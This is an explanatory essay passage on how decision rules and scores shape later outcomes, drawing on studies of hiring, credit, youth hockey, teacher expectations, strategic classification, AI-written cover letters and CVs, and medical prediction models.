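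### One selection leads to another

Being selected also leaves a record that other people use in their own selections. Someone who got a job because of their chess can put the job on their CV, and the next employer may hire them for their experience without asking about chess. This effect can outlast the rule by decades, because the job stays on their CV after the first employer drops the rule.

We usually can't tell whether a first job helped somebody or whether the employer picked a person who would have done well anyway. Pallais (2014) avoided this problem in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* by hiring 952 workers at random in an online marketplace, then giving some a detailed public evaluation and others a coarse one. Being hired substantially improved workers' later employment, and a detailed evaluation also improved it. Both evaluation groups had been hired, so the benefit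 of a detailed evaluation came from what later employers could read about a worker, not from what the worker had learned on the job.

Pallais chose the workers at random, so being chosen did not depend on their ability, but it still improved their prospects. If the experiment had hired only chess players, playing chess would have begun to predict who found work in that marketplace, even if it did not help anyone do the work. The experiment is weaker evidence about how selection affects job performance, because the outcome that improved was employment.

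Pallais argues that so many workers lack a first job because hiring a beginner produces information about that person's ability that other employers can use for free. The first employer bears the cost and the worker gets most of the benefit, so employers hire too few beginners. Where first jobs are scarce for this reason, the rule that decides who gets one can affect careers at many other companies.

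A record can also do harm. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, studied a change in Swedish policy that affected how long past defaults remained public. People whose defaults disappeared from the record earlier were more likely to have a job and less likely to be self-employed, and they earned more. Both groups had defaulted, so the difference came from whether others could still find out, and the harm could end when the registry deleted the record.

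Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2016), in *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation*, followed the whole sequence from a loan to a lower credit score to default. They studied a British lender that made small loans at an average interest rate of more than 700% a year. Applicants were assigned to loan officers almost at random, and some officers approved more applications than others. In a sample of 51,355 first-time applicants, they compared people who got lenient officers with people who got strict ones to estimate the effect of taking out a loan.

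Taking out an expensive loan lowered the average applicant's credit score by 4.7% within the same quarter, even though their repayment record had not worsened. These borrowers later applied for more credit but got no more of it from ordinary lenders, and they defaulted more often. The cost of repaying the loan could by itself explain the defaults, so Liberman and colleagues looked at applicants whose scores were already so low that another expensive loan could not lower them. These applicants paid similar interest rates, but taking out a loan had no detectable effect on how often they defaulted. Liberman and colleagues conclude that the lower score, rather than the cost of repayment, hurt the average applicant.

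This inference is reasonable but indirect. It compares results for different people, obtained with different statistical methods, and those with the lowest scores may have had little ordinary credit left to lose. Azevedo, Lafortune and colleagues (2019) found something similar at a bank in Paraguay that offered loans to applicants who scored above an algorithm's cut-off. Applicants who qualified ended up with lower credit scores than those who just missed out, though there was only limited evidence that they left more debt unpaid.

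### Birth month in ice hockey

Youth sport is an unusually clear example of a chain of selections because the feature is a person's birthday, which practice can't change. Canadian children play hockey in age groups with a cut-off date of 1 January. A boy born in January may be almost a year older than a teammate born in December, so he is likely to be bigger, stronger and more skilful. Coaches pick the better players for elite teams, where they may get better teaching and more encouragement. *Born at the Wrong Time* (Deaner, Lowen and Cobley, 2013) reports that nearly 40% of the players in elite Canadian junior teams were born between January and March.

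If the better coaching makes the older boys better players, their birth month has become a cause of their success, much as chess did for the employer's recruits. If the league grouped children differently, birth month would stop being a cause for new players, but adults would keep the skills they had learned.

Deaner and colleagues tested what happens next using the National Hockey League (NHL) draft, in which professional teams take turns choosing young players. They studied 2,736 Canadian players, excluding goalkeepers, drafted between 1980 and 2006. Of these, 36% were born in the first quarter of the year and 14.5% in the fourth. If teams judged talent correctly, players drafted at the same point should have had equally good careers on average, whatever their birthdays.

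Drafted players born in the fourth quarter of the year had longer careers than those born in the first, with 25% playing at least 400 games in the league, compared with 13%. After adjusting for draft position, playing position, height and year, Deaner and colleagues estimated that fourth-quarter players played 162 more games than first-quarter players, so the difference wasn't due to teams drafting the younger players sooner. Teams drafted players born in the second half of the year more than 40 places later than their careers warranted. This bias didn't shrink over the 27 years studied, even though the effect of birth month in hockey had received plenty of publicity.

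So early selection had not made the older boys as good as the scouts believed. Deaner suggests two explanations in Grand Valley State University's *The NHL drafts the wrong players due to birthday bias*. Scouts may overvalue a place on an elite junior team, which older boys are more likely to have. Or the younger boys may develop better work habits because they have to struggle, and then improve more as adults. If the second explanation is right, passing over these boys helped those who stayed in the sport, but it may also have driven others out.

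An early birthday may still have been an advantage overall. The percentages imply that about 130 of the first-quarter players reached 400 games, compared with about 100 of the fourth-quarter players. If similar numbers of boys are born in each quarter, a boy born in January was more likely to have a long NHL career than one born in December, even though the reverse was true among drafted players. An analyst with data only on drafted players would think that an early birthday was a handicap, for much the same reason that the employer's staff records could make chess look harmful.

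Among the very best hockey players, the overall advantage of being born early in the year seems to disappear. Deaner and colleagues cite an earlier study in which players born from January to March made up fewer than 25% of Canada's All-Star and Olympic players, and *The relative age effect reversal among the National Hockey League elite* (2017) also reports a reversal.

The draft itself then affects careers. Deaner and colleagues found that, among players who scored at the same rate, each place further down the draft went with about 0.7 fewer games, or about 70 fewer games for a player drafted 100 places later. They think that when a player's value is unclear, teams give more chances to those they have invested more in. This fits the data, but teams may also have known things about early picks that the scoring statistics missed. Either way, games played is a doubtful measure of whether a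 team was right to draft a player early, because the same teams decide who plays.

### A workplace built around the people it selected

After ten years of favouring chess players, the company may have changed to suit them. Managers explain plans by comparing them to chess openings, and the person who understands the stock system answers questions at the chess club every lunch break. New recruits who play chess then learn the job faster, even if nobody has seen their rating.

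In a workplace built around chess players, chess skill helps rather than the score, because a forged rating is no help to someone who can't follow the conversation. When managers hand out training by score, a forged rating would work as well as a real one. An experiment that gave people chess lessons but kept their ratings secret would therefore find a benefit in the chess players' workplace, as in world 2, but none in a company that only trained people by score.

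This effect would outlast the rule, fading only as the company changed its habits or hired enough people who don't play. In the meantime, managers who wanted to keep the rule could truthfully say that chess players do better at this company, much as Merton's trade unionists could point to real strikebreaking. The credit, hockey and marketplace studies do not isolate this kind of effect, so its usual size is unknown.

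### When managers and teachers know the score

A manager who knows that a recruit has a high score may give them more help, and their work may improve as a result. Or the manager may give the same work a higher rating. If the employer uses managers' ratings to measure performance, the slope will rise in both cases, even though in the second the work is no better. Managers should stop inflating ratings when they can no longer see the scores, but the old ratings stay in the records, and the employer may fit its next model to them.

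Psychologists have mostly used schools to study how expectations affect people. In an experiment published in 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that a new test had identified the children who were about to make great intellectual progress. In fact, they had picked 20% of the pupils at random. Eight months later, these children had gained nearly 4 IQ points more than the others. Critics immediately questioned how the researchers had measured IQ.

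Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, combined 18 experiments of this type. On average, false good news about children raised their IQ by 0.11 standard deviations, which is less than 2 IQ points. The effect depended heavily on how long the teachers had already known the children:

| Weeks of contact before teachers got the information | Experiments | Average effect, in standard deviations |
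|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 |
| More than 2 | 8 | −0.04 |

The obvious explanation is that teachers who know a child don't believe a test result that contradicts their own experience. In one experiment with long prior contact, 61% of the teachers later said that the information had not led them to expect any improvement. But Raudenbush points out that researchers who approached teachers early also tended to do more to convince them. One falsified the children's past grades and earlier teachers' ratings as well as their IQ scores. Larger experiments also tended to find smaller effects, although prior contact still mattered after Raudenbush adjusted for this.

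Some of the testers knew which children were supposed to do well, and this may have raised those children's scores. One experiment directly compared testers who knew with testers who didn't, and found effects of 0.85 and 0.19 standard deviations. Across all the experiments in which teachers had known the children for two weeks or less, the difference was much smaller, with effects of 0.34 for testers who knew and 0.21 for testers who didn't. The testers' knowledge can't explain the whole effect, because the children also did better with testers who didn't know.

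In *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, Jussim and Harber (2005) reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that the effects are real but typically small, and more likely to fade than to build up over time. They thought that powerful effects might occur among pupils from stigmatized groups, and that teachers' expectations may predict how pupils do mostly because the expectations are accurate. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021) cites their finding that only slightly more than a third of the attempts to replicate the original experiment succeeded. Rosenthal's own attempt also failed, though Raudenbush estimates that the teachers in it had already known their pupils for three weeks.

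Even these figures may be too high. Lee Jussim argues in the book chapter *Teacher Expectations* that journals rarely publish small studies that find no effect, so the small studies they do publish exaggerate the effect.

A manager who receives a chess score on a recruit's first day is like a teacher who has not yet met the pupils, so the score may have some influence at the start. The experiments suggest that it would have much less if managers first saw the scores after working with the recruits for a month. But the experiments changed only what teachers believed and did not give the favoured children a better school or a training budget, so we can't use them to estimate β when an employer both raises expectations and provides resources.

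### When help goes to people with low scores

An employer could instead give extra training to the recruits with the lowest scores. Suppose each unit of score now *reduces* performance by 0.5 through the training a person misses, so β = −0.5. With a weight of 0.30, the slope in the first year is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15. The employer refits the model and uses 0.15 as the new weight, which narrows the differences in training, and the slope rises to 0.225. After another refit it falls to 0.1875 and eventually settles at 0.3/1.5 = 0.20.

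Chess skill has become a cause of performance in this company too, but here it makes performance worse. In the limit, a recruit who raises their chess skill by 1 gets a score 0.20 higher, loses some training, and performs 0.10 worse. A manager who saw the slope fall from 0.30 to 0.15 might decide that weak chess players had never needed much help and close the programme. The slope would then return to 0.30 among the next recruits, because the help had reduced it.

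Research on expectations contains hints of such negative feedback. Raudenbush mentions an experiment that the analysis of 18 experiments left out, in which the subjects were intellectually disabled children. The children the researchers had described as promising ended up with *lower* IQs, possibly because the counsellors spent more time with children who seemed to need it more.

Feedback can also be negative when a high score brings people something that harms them. A study by Enrique Seira and coauthors found that when borrowers got another credit card from a different lender, default on their earlier cards rose by 92%. The effect did not occur among low-risk applicants, only among people on the margin of getting any bank credit. For them, a score just high enough to get the card made default more likely.

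People's responses to a prediction can work against it for a while and then stop. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of borrowers in Peru whose credit ratings fell because of currency movements, not anything they had done. In the following year, they were more likely than others to pay off their credit cards completely, which the researchers interpret as a response to a "wake-up call". Over the next two years, however, they were more likely to leave the consumer loan market.

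## How applicants respond to a criterion they know about

The training rule changes what happens to recruits after the employer scores them. If applicants know that the employer likes chess, the rule can also change them before they are scored, because some will practise.

Computer scientists study such responses under the name *strategic classification*, which comes from a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and three colleagues. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, sets out the order of events. The employer announces a rule, each applicant sees it and decides whether to change a feature, and the employer then applies the rule to the changed features. If an applicant starts with feature x, they choose the new feature x′ that maximizes

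(value of the decision they get with x′) − (cost of moving from x to x′).

So applicants change a feature when they gain more from the decision than the change costs them.

Suppose the employer hires everyone whose chess skill is at least 1.28, which is the top tenth of applicants. A job is worth 1 to each applicant, and each extra unit of chess skill takes time and effort worth 2 to them. Anyone less than 0.5 below the cutoff then practises until they reach exactly 1.28, and nobody else practises. The share of applicants who qualify rises from 10% to 22%.

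An employer who foresees this can move the line up to 1.78. Only people who started at 1.28 or above find it worthwhile to reach 1.78, so the employer hires the same people it would have hired if nobody had practised. But about 60% of them now have to practise to get in, and in world 1, where chess itself contributes nothing, the practice does not help their work.

According to Podimata, the 2016 paper showed how to compute nearly optimal rules of this kind when each level of a feature has a set cost and moving between two levels costs the difference. It also showed that a good rule can be impossible to learn with other kinds of cost.

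If the employer hands out training in proportion to the score, there is no cutoff to reach, and every bit of extra skill helps. Let the score be θ times chess skill, with each unit of score worth 1 to the applicant. Let the burden of practising an amount a be ka²/2, so that each further hour is harder than the last. The applicant maximizes θa − ka²/2 by choosing a = θ/k. This does not depend on how well they played at the start, so everyone with the same k practises the same amount. But k may differ between people because some have more free time, can pay for a coach, or learn faster.

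### Gaming, improvement and signalling

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, compare the average outcome before and after people respond to a rule. A rule that raises the average encourages *improvement*, and any other rule encourages *gaming*. One of their examples is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more in order to get hired will improve. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions are gaming. Practising chess is improvement in world 2, where chess causes performance, and gaming in world 1.

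Miller and colleagues note that people usually judge a response from the point of view of whoever runs the system. Someone an algorithm underrates may have a good reason to influence it, even if their work stays the same.

An applicant can also change a feature to show the employer something that was already true. The economist Michael Spence described this in 1973 as *signalling*. Suppose a job is worth 10 to every applicant, and the effort of earning a certificate that teaches nothing useful is a burden of 6 for able people and 12 for everyone else, in the same units. Only the able people will get the certificate, so an employer who hires certificate holders gets able staff. The certificate works because it takes able people less effort. If somebody finds a way to reduce the burden to 1 for everyone, all applicants will get the certificate, and the employer will no longer be able to use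 it to choose between them.

Getting the certificate is gaming by Miller and colleagues' definition, because it improves nobody's work. Yet it helps the employer predict who will do well. To judge whether a rule will keep working, the employer therefore needs to know both whether people will game it and who will find that easiest.

### What practice does to the chess numbers

In world 1, if we leave training aside for the moment, each applicant's rating is now C + P, where C is the skill they would have had without practice and P is the effect of practice. Practice does not change performance.

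If everyone practises the same amount, all ratings rise equally and the slope stays at 0.30. The old model then overestimates everyone's performance by a constant, which the employer can subtract, and the ranking of applicants doesn't change.

Suppose instead that practice varies between people for reasons unrelated to their ability, such as free time, and has a variance of 1. The variance of the ratings doubles from 1 to 2, while the covariance of rating and performance stays at 0.3. The slope, which is the covariance divided by the variance of the ratings, falls to 0.3/2 = 0.15. The employer can't tell whether a high rating comes from ability or from extra time to practise. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik analysed this kind of information loss in their 2019 paper "Muddled Information".

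If able people learn faster, practice can signal ability. Let P = 0.5A, so that the rating is 0.5A + 0.5A + noise, or A + noise. Its variance is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, and its covariance with performance is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The slope is 0.6/1.75, or about 0.34, and the correlation rises from 0.30 to about 0.45.

Alternatively, less able players may practise more, perhaps because a new app helps them most. If P = −0.5A, the practice cancels the effect of ability, and ratings no longer predict performance.

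| How applicants practise | Slope | Correlation | Average performance of the top tenth by rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody practises | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Everyone practises equally | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Practice is unrelated to ability | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Able people practise more | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Able people practise less | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average performance of *all* applicants is the same in every row. Practice only affects how well the employer can choose among them. In world 2, by contrast, each unit of practice would raise a person's performance by 0.3, and the slope would stay at 0.30 even if practice were unrelated to ability.

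The table holds the amount of practice fixed, but applicants would probably practise less if chess counted for less. If the employer in the third row cuts the weight on chess from 0.30 to 0.15, applicants practise half as much, the variance of practice falls to 0.25, and the slope recovers to 0.3/1.25 = 0.24.

Now suppose that practice is unrelated to ability and that the employer also gives high scorers better training, with the same feedback strength as before, β = 0.5. The slope in each year's records is 0.15 plus 0.5 times the weight in use. In the first year the weight is 0.30, so the slope is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. Refitting the model gives the employer the same weight every year, because 0.15/(1 − 0.5) = 0.30. Applicants therefore have no reason to change how much they practise.

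Before the rule, recruits with a rating of 1 had an average ability of 0.5, which accounted for their whole lead of 0.30. Now recruits with that rating have an average ability of 0.25, which accounts for 0.15 of the lead, and the employer's training produces the other 0.15. Because the slope hasn't changed, an analyst who tracked it over several years might conclude that the rule had affected nobody. Hardt's method of recovering β from two successive changes in the slope also fails, because both changes are 0.

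The analyst could still notice that the ratings have spread out, which also raises the correlation from 0.30 to about 0.40. But if β were about 0.31, the correlation would settle at its original 0.30 and the slope at about 0.22. So an unchanged slope or correlation doesn't show that nothing has changed.

### Why rewarding improvement requires knowledge of causes

An employer might want a rule that encourages applicants to become better at the job, rather than only better at chess. Miller and colleagues proved that anyone with a general method for designing such rules could also use it to discover what causes what.

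Suppose a consultant asks for a full set of records and a list of how hard it is for people to change each feature. The consultant then either supplies a rule that will raise the average outcome or reports that no such rule exists, and is always right. You know that chess and performance are directly linked, but not which causes the other. You tell the consultant that applicants can change their chess with no effort, and that changing anything else would take more effort than any decision could be worth to them.

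If chess causes performance, as in world 2, then some change in people's chess would raise their performance, and the consultant can supply a rule that gets people to make that change by rewarding it. If good performance leads people to take up chess, as in world 3, changing their chess can't affect their performance, and the consultant has to report that no such rule exists. You can infer the direction of causation from either answer. With more features, you can find the direction of every link by repeating the question for each linked pair.

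The records are the same in worlds 2 and 3, so the consultant can't have found the answer in them and must already have known something about causes, for example from an experiment. A method that only fits models to records therefore cannot reliably produce rules that reward improvement, however good its predictions are.

The proof assumes there are no hidden common causes, so it covers world 1 only if ability is among the measured features. It also assumes that wherever one thing causes another, people can change the cause in a way that raises the effect on average. This second assumption fails if, for example, a risky working method makes good results better and bad results worse to the same extent. The method affects performance, but using it more or less won't raise the average.

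The theorem is about a method that works for any set of records and costs. An employer who tries a single rule may happen to reward something useful without knowing why. An employer can also learn about causes by experimenting, so Miller and colleagues don't claim the task is hopeless.

A rule can reward improvement even if it uses no features that cause the outcome. An exam mark doesn't make anyone knowledgeable, but an exam can get people to study if studying is the easiest way to a better mark. In a small model by Miller and colleagues, X is study, Y = X + noise is knowledge, Z = Y + noise is the exam mark, and the rule rewards only Z. People can raise X, Z or both, and the effort of doing both includes a term c that is negative if working on one makes the other easier. In their example, people respond by changing X by −c, so average knowledge also changes by −c. If c is −0.5, it rises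 by 0.5. If c is zero, people work only on the mark, for instance by learning tricks for the test, and their knowledge doesn't change.

So the employer has to know both whether chess affects the work and what applicants will do to raise their ratings. If memorizing openings is the quickest way to do that, applicants may learn little under a rule that rewards ratings, even if serious chess study would have helped them.

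### Whether people respond as precisely as the model assumes

In the basic model, applicants know the rule exactly and respond to it perfectly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that this is a poor description of people facing a yes-or-no decision. If the employer hires at 1.28 and everyone within reach practises just enough to be hired, applicants should cluster at exactly 1.28, with nobody between 0.78 and 1.28.

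Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for such patterns in earlier research and mostly did not find them:

- In US credit data from 2003, scores ran from 300 to 850, and lenders commonly required 620 for their best rates. The distribution of scores shows no jump at 620.
- Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which affects how many customers come. A restaurant just short of the next half star has a reason to post fake reviews, but there is no significant jump at the rounding points.
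- In New York's high school exams, there *were* jumps at the pass marks, because teachers nudged their students' marks over the line. After the state reformed grading in 2012, the jumps disappeared, although students still had every reason to pass.
- In a field experiment in Kenya, an app paid people if it guessed from their phone use that they had a high income. People who saw the exact formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who did not see it often went in the wrong direction.

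This is evidence against perfectly precise gaming, but not against gaming in general. Few borrowers can move their credit score by a chosen number of points, and, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, lenders use different cut-offs and consider other factors too. A smooth distribution could therefore hide a lot of imprecise gaming. The New York teachers, who knew the pass mark and could control the grade, did what the model predicts.

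An employer who designs a rule for perfect gamers can do harm if some applicants are not. Suppose the employer sets the line at 1.78 to allow for practice, but a few applicants never practise. The only people left between 1.28 and 1.78 are good players who did not practise. When the employer refits its rule, it finds that it is losing these people and lowers the line to 1.28. Now people who started at 0.78 can practise their way in, so the next refit raises the line again. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that in a model of this kind, the line swings back and forth forever, even if only a tiny minority never practise.

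They also examined the *social burden* of a rule, which is how much effort or money qualified people must spend, on average, to be accepted. They compared many kinds of populations, assuming only that nobody spends more on changing a feature than the decision is worth to them, and that lowering the line never hurts anyone's chances. Of these, a population of perfect gamers leads the employer to set the highest line, which puts the largest burden on qualified applicants.

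As an alternative, they propose a model in which each person responds as if the line were slightly higher or lower than it is, by a random amount. Applicants then no longer crowd at the line, there is always some rule that small adjustments would not improve on the data it produces, and the best line is lower. The model's main advantage is that an employer can predict how applicants will respond to a new rule by estimating only how hard the feature is to change and how far people tend to miss the line.

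### Cover letters written by AI

Employers have long treated a tailored cover letter as a sign that an applicant wants the job and would be good at it, because such applicants find it easier to write one. On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where freelancers bid for short jobs, released a tool that could write a tailored letter with one click, and clients could not see who had used it.

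In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied 5.8 million bids for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured each letter's tailoring by how many distinctive words it shared with the job description. Only freelancers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the researchers compared how letters changed for freelancers with and without access. Access increased tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool increased it by 1.31.

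The tool most helped freelancers whose earlier letters had been generic. Those whose letters had been one standard deviation more tailored than average gained about half as much from access as the average freelancer. This resembles the last row of the table in the chess example, where practice cancels out the differences that made ratings informative. Most users put in little effort of their own. They sent more than three quarters of the letters within a minute of clicking the button.

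After the release, the link between tailoring and callbacks (a client starting a private chat with a bidder) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and getting the job disappeared. Clients who had hired on the site shortly before the release discounted tailored letters more than new clients did. The link weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Freelancers who still wrote their own letters therefore benefited less from tailoring them, because clients could not reliably tell which letters had been written without the tool.

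This part of the study compares the market before and after the tool's release, without a comparison group of clients unaffected by the tool. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the site's tool from that of chatbots in general. Either way, the cause would be that writing had become easier. Even before the tool's release, tailoring explained only about 0.03% of the variation in callbacks, though any feature would explain little when a client gets 50 bids and replies to a few.

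Callbacks measure how clients reacted to the letters, but not whether the letters still predicted good work. Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this in *Making Talk Cheap*, using data on coding jobs from the same site and a language model to judge how well each letter fitted the job. Before language models became common, a letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Clients had good reason to value tailored letters, because tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job. After language models became common, tailored letters no longer predicted completion.

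Galdin and Silbert could observe completion only for the freelancers who got the job, just as the chess employer's records covered only its staff. But this missing data probably doesn't explain the change, because clients were relying on letters less than before, which by itself should have strengthened the correlation among the people they hired.

They then simulated the market as it had been before these tools, but without informative letters. Clients in the simulation hired freelancers from the most able fifth 19% less often and those from the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they were at a disadvantage when everyone had to compete on price. Average wages fell by 5%. Clients were about as well off as before, because the lower prices made up for the weaker hires.

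Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that clients filled or that freelancers completed in the months after the release. This result is closer to the simulation's than it looks, because freelancers used the tool for only about a sixth of their letters in this period, whereas the simulation makes every letter useless. Even then, clients in the simulation fill only 1.5% fewer jobs. The simulation's largest effect is on which freelancers get hired, and an overall hiring rate doesn't measure that.

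Clients on the site could also use a freelancer's reputation score, which summarizes past reviews, and the link between that score and callbacks grew by 22%. This favours people who already have a record over beginners, who have none to show, as in Pallais's experiment. Employers who hire school leavers may have no such substitute. Reputation is not a complete substitute on Freelancer.com either, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that it and the other facts visible on a profile account for only about 3% of the differences in ability.

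### Interviews that an AI evaluates

Applicants often don't know what a rule rewards, so they respond to what they believe it rewards. Podimata reports that researchers have proposed several models of such partial information, but that none has become standard.

In experiments, people's beliefs about AI affect how they present themselves. For *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), Jonas Görgen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse asked 2,370 people to rank their own qualities as if applying for a job. Those who thought an AI would assess them ranked analytical qualities slightly higher than those who expected a human. A third group first had to write down a reason why an AI might be able to focus on emotion and intuition. This group ranked analytical qualities lower than the group who expected a human.

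The effects were small, with a correlation of 0.06 between the type of assessor and the ranking, and an effect of 0.11 for the exercise about intuition. But the reversal is good evidence that people were responding to a belief about the criterion, since nothing else about the task had changed. According to the University of St. Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, the shift appeared consistently across the project's twelve studies, which had 13,342 participants, some of them applying for real jobs.

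If all applicants shift equally in response to the criterion, their ranking stays the same. But people who read about AI hiring may shift more than others, which could change the ranking. An employer looking for intuitive people would then mistake these readers for analytical types.

Some applicants go further and exaggerate. Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues, in *From Opacity to Transparency*, studied one-way video interviews, in which applicants record answers to set questions. Melancon (2026) summarizes the results for the University of Georgia in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* Among hundreds of online job seekers, those who knew that an AI would evaluate them reported considerably more exaggeration than those who expected a human, and an analysis of their videos supported these reports. They said they needed to embellish because they could not tell what the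 system was selecting for.

The AI system, a popular one among employers, gave people who exaggerated the same scores as people who honestly described the same qualifications. Human evaluators who watched the videos generally marked the exaggerators down. Switching to AI evaluation could therefore hurt an employer in two ways, because it encourages applicants to exaggerate and doesn't detect when they do.

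In a further experiment, the researchers told one group what the AI would look for, such as facial expressions, sentiment and keywords, and which qualities it would rate, such as teamwork. This group behaved as authentically as people who expected a human assessor. The result is evidence against the common fear that explaining a criterion helps people game it, though it may not last if applicants start to practise the right expressions and keywords. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, a theoretical analysis, finds that disclosing a criterion can be worthwhile because it gives people a reason to improve useful features.

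AI interviews do not all make applicants less honest. *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces*, a field study with real job applicants, compared three designs of interview software. Some designs increased honest or deceptive self-presentation and others reduced it. The study relied on applicants' own reports, and applicants may not admit to deceiving an employer they hope will hire them. Still, it suggests that the effect depends on how the software appears to applicants, and that an employer should test its own system instead of relying on results from another.

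### CVs that an AI both writes and scores

When a language model screens CVs, applicants may not have to guess the criterion, because they can ask a similar model to write the CV.

In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested how two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, scored CVs. The group's *Humanless Resources?* reports that on both platforms, CVs written by ChatGPT scored higher than CVs the applicants had written themselves, even though the ChatGPT versions contained unfilled placeholders, such as a bracketed note in place of the applicant's degree. On Talenteria, the best ChatGPT score beat the worst human-written one by 3.67 points out of 10.

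That figure exaggerates the difference because it compares the two extremes. In a stricter comparison, for the technologist job on Talenteria, the ChatGPT CV never scored below 4.4 and the human-written one never scored above 3.3. That gap of at least 1.1 points is still large, though neither CV would have reached 6, the minimum score Privacy International later set for an interview.

In this small test, described in Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), two members of staff each applied to ten identical listings for one job. They pasted the whole job advertisement into ChatGPT and asked for a CV based on it, whereas their own CVs were "bare-bones" lists of education and experience. The platforms may have rewarded the advertisement's wording or the extra detail rather than the style of an AI. The test would have been more informative if the applicants had also tailored a CV by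 hand.

Identical CVs also got different scores. On Talenteria, the same human-written CV for a legal job scored from 5.5 to 7.23, so a cut-off of 6 would have rejected the applicant on some attempts but not others. On Manatal, the same ChatGPT CV scored both 55% and 78%. This noise weakens the link between score and performance, much as unrelated practice does, but without any effort by applicants. It also gives people a reason to apply repeatedly if the employer lets them.

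Talenteria (2026) replied to Privacy International that AI evaluation of CVs may involve some variability, that human reviewers also disagree, and that it could not comment conclusively without the test data. It added that it had since moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5. Manatal did not reply.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, ran a much larger test that dealt with some of these problems. They had several language models write their own versions of 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools became common. The models then chose between versions. After controlling for the quality of the content, most models were strongly biased toward their own version over the human one, with a bias of 67% to 82% for the major models.

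Preferences between models were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 clearly preferred its own CVs to LLaMA 3.3's and, less strongly, to GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 did not consistently prefer their own CVs to those of other models. An applicant might therefore gain a lot from using any language model, but only sometimes gain more from using the same one as the employer.

Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. The difference was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. If everyone used the same model, this advantage would disappear. While only some people do, the employer is partly selecting for the use of a particular tool, and that use might later appear in its records as a feature of successful applicants.

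Unlike the chess employer, a company with this problem never chose the criterion and may not know it has one. Xu and colleagues found that such a company could reduce the bias by telling the model to ignore who or what had written a CV, or by having it vote alongside smaller models that are worse at recognizing their own writing. These measures cut the preference for AI-written over human-written CVs by 17% to 63%, depending on the model. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so an employer would have to repeat the test on the model it uses now.

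## Testing whether a deployed score has changed its outcome

An employer that has used a score for several years will probably judge it by how well it predicts. Once the slope has settled, the chess employer would find the results of this check reassuring, but couldn't tell from them that half of the slope comes from its own decisions about training. Recruits with C = 1 have a score of 0.60 and perform 0.60 above the average, as predicted, and the correlation between chess and performance has risen from 0.30 to 0.53.

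### Accurate models that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that using a model that predicts how patients will fare can make them worse off while the model's accuracy stays the same or even improves. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everybody with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to reserve the treatment for the patients likely to live longest, and it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital is now withholding the treatment from the people it would have helped.

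Suppose that half of the patients have fast-growing tumours, and that 40% of them survive for six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive either way. Under the new rule, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%. Medical researchers often judge a model by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC *rises* from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

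van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means in a simple case, where patients fall into two groups and the hospital used to treat both alike. The model then changes the treatment of only one group. If the hospital now treats only patients with a good outlook and used to treat everybody, a rise in AUC means that the patients who lost the treatment are doing worse. If it used to treat nobody, the same rise means that the patients who gained the treatment are doing better.

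The opposite holds in both cases when a hospital instead treats the patients at high risk. For example, if doctors start giving cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, the AUC may fall. Similarly, a dropout model looks less accurate when schools help the students it flagged.

In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming unusually strong treatment effects. They used no patient data, so we don't know how often this happens in hospitals. They also note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, which would not reveal the harm.

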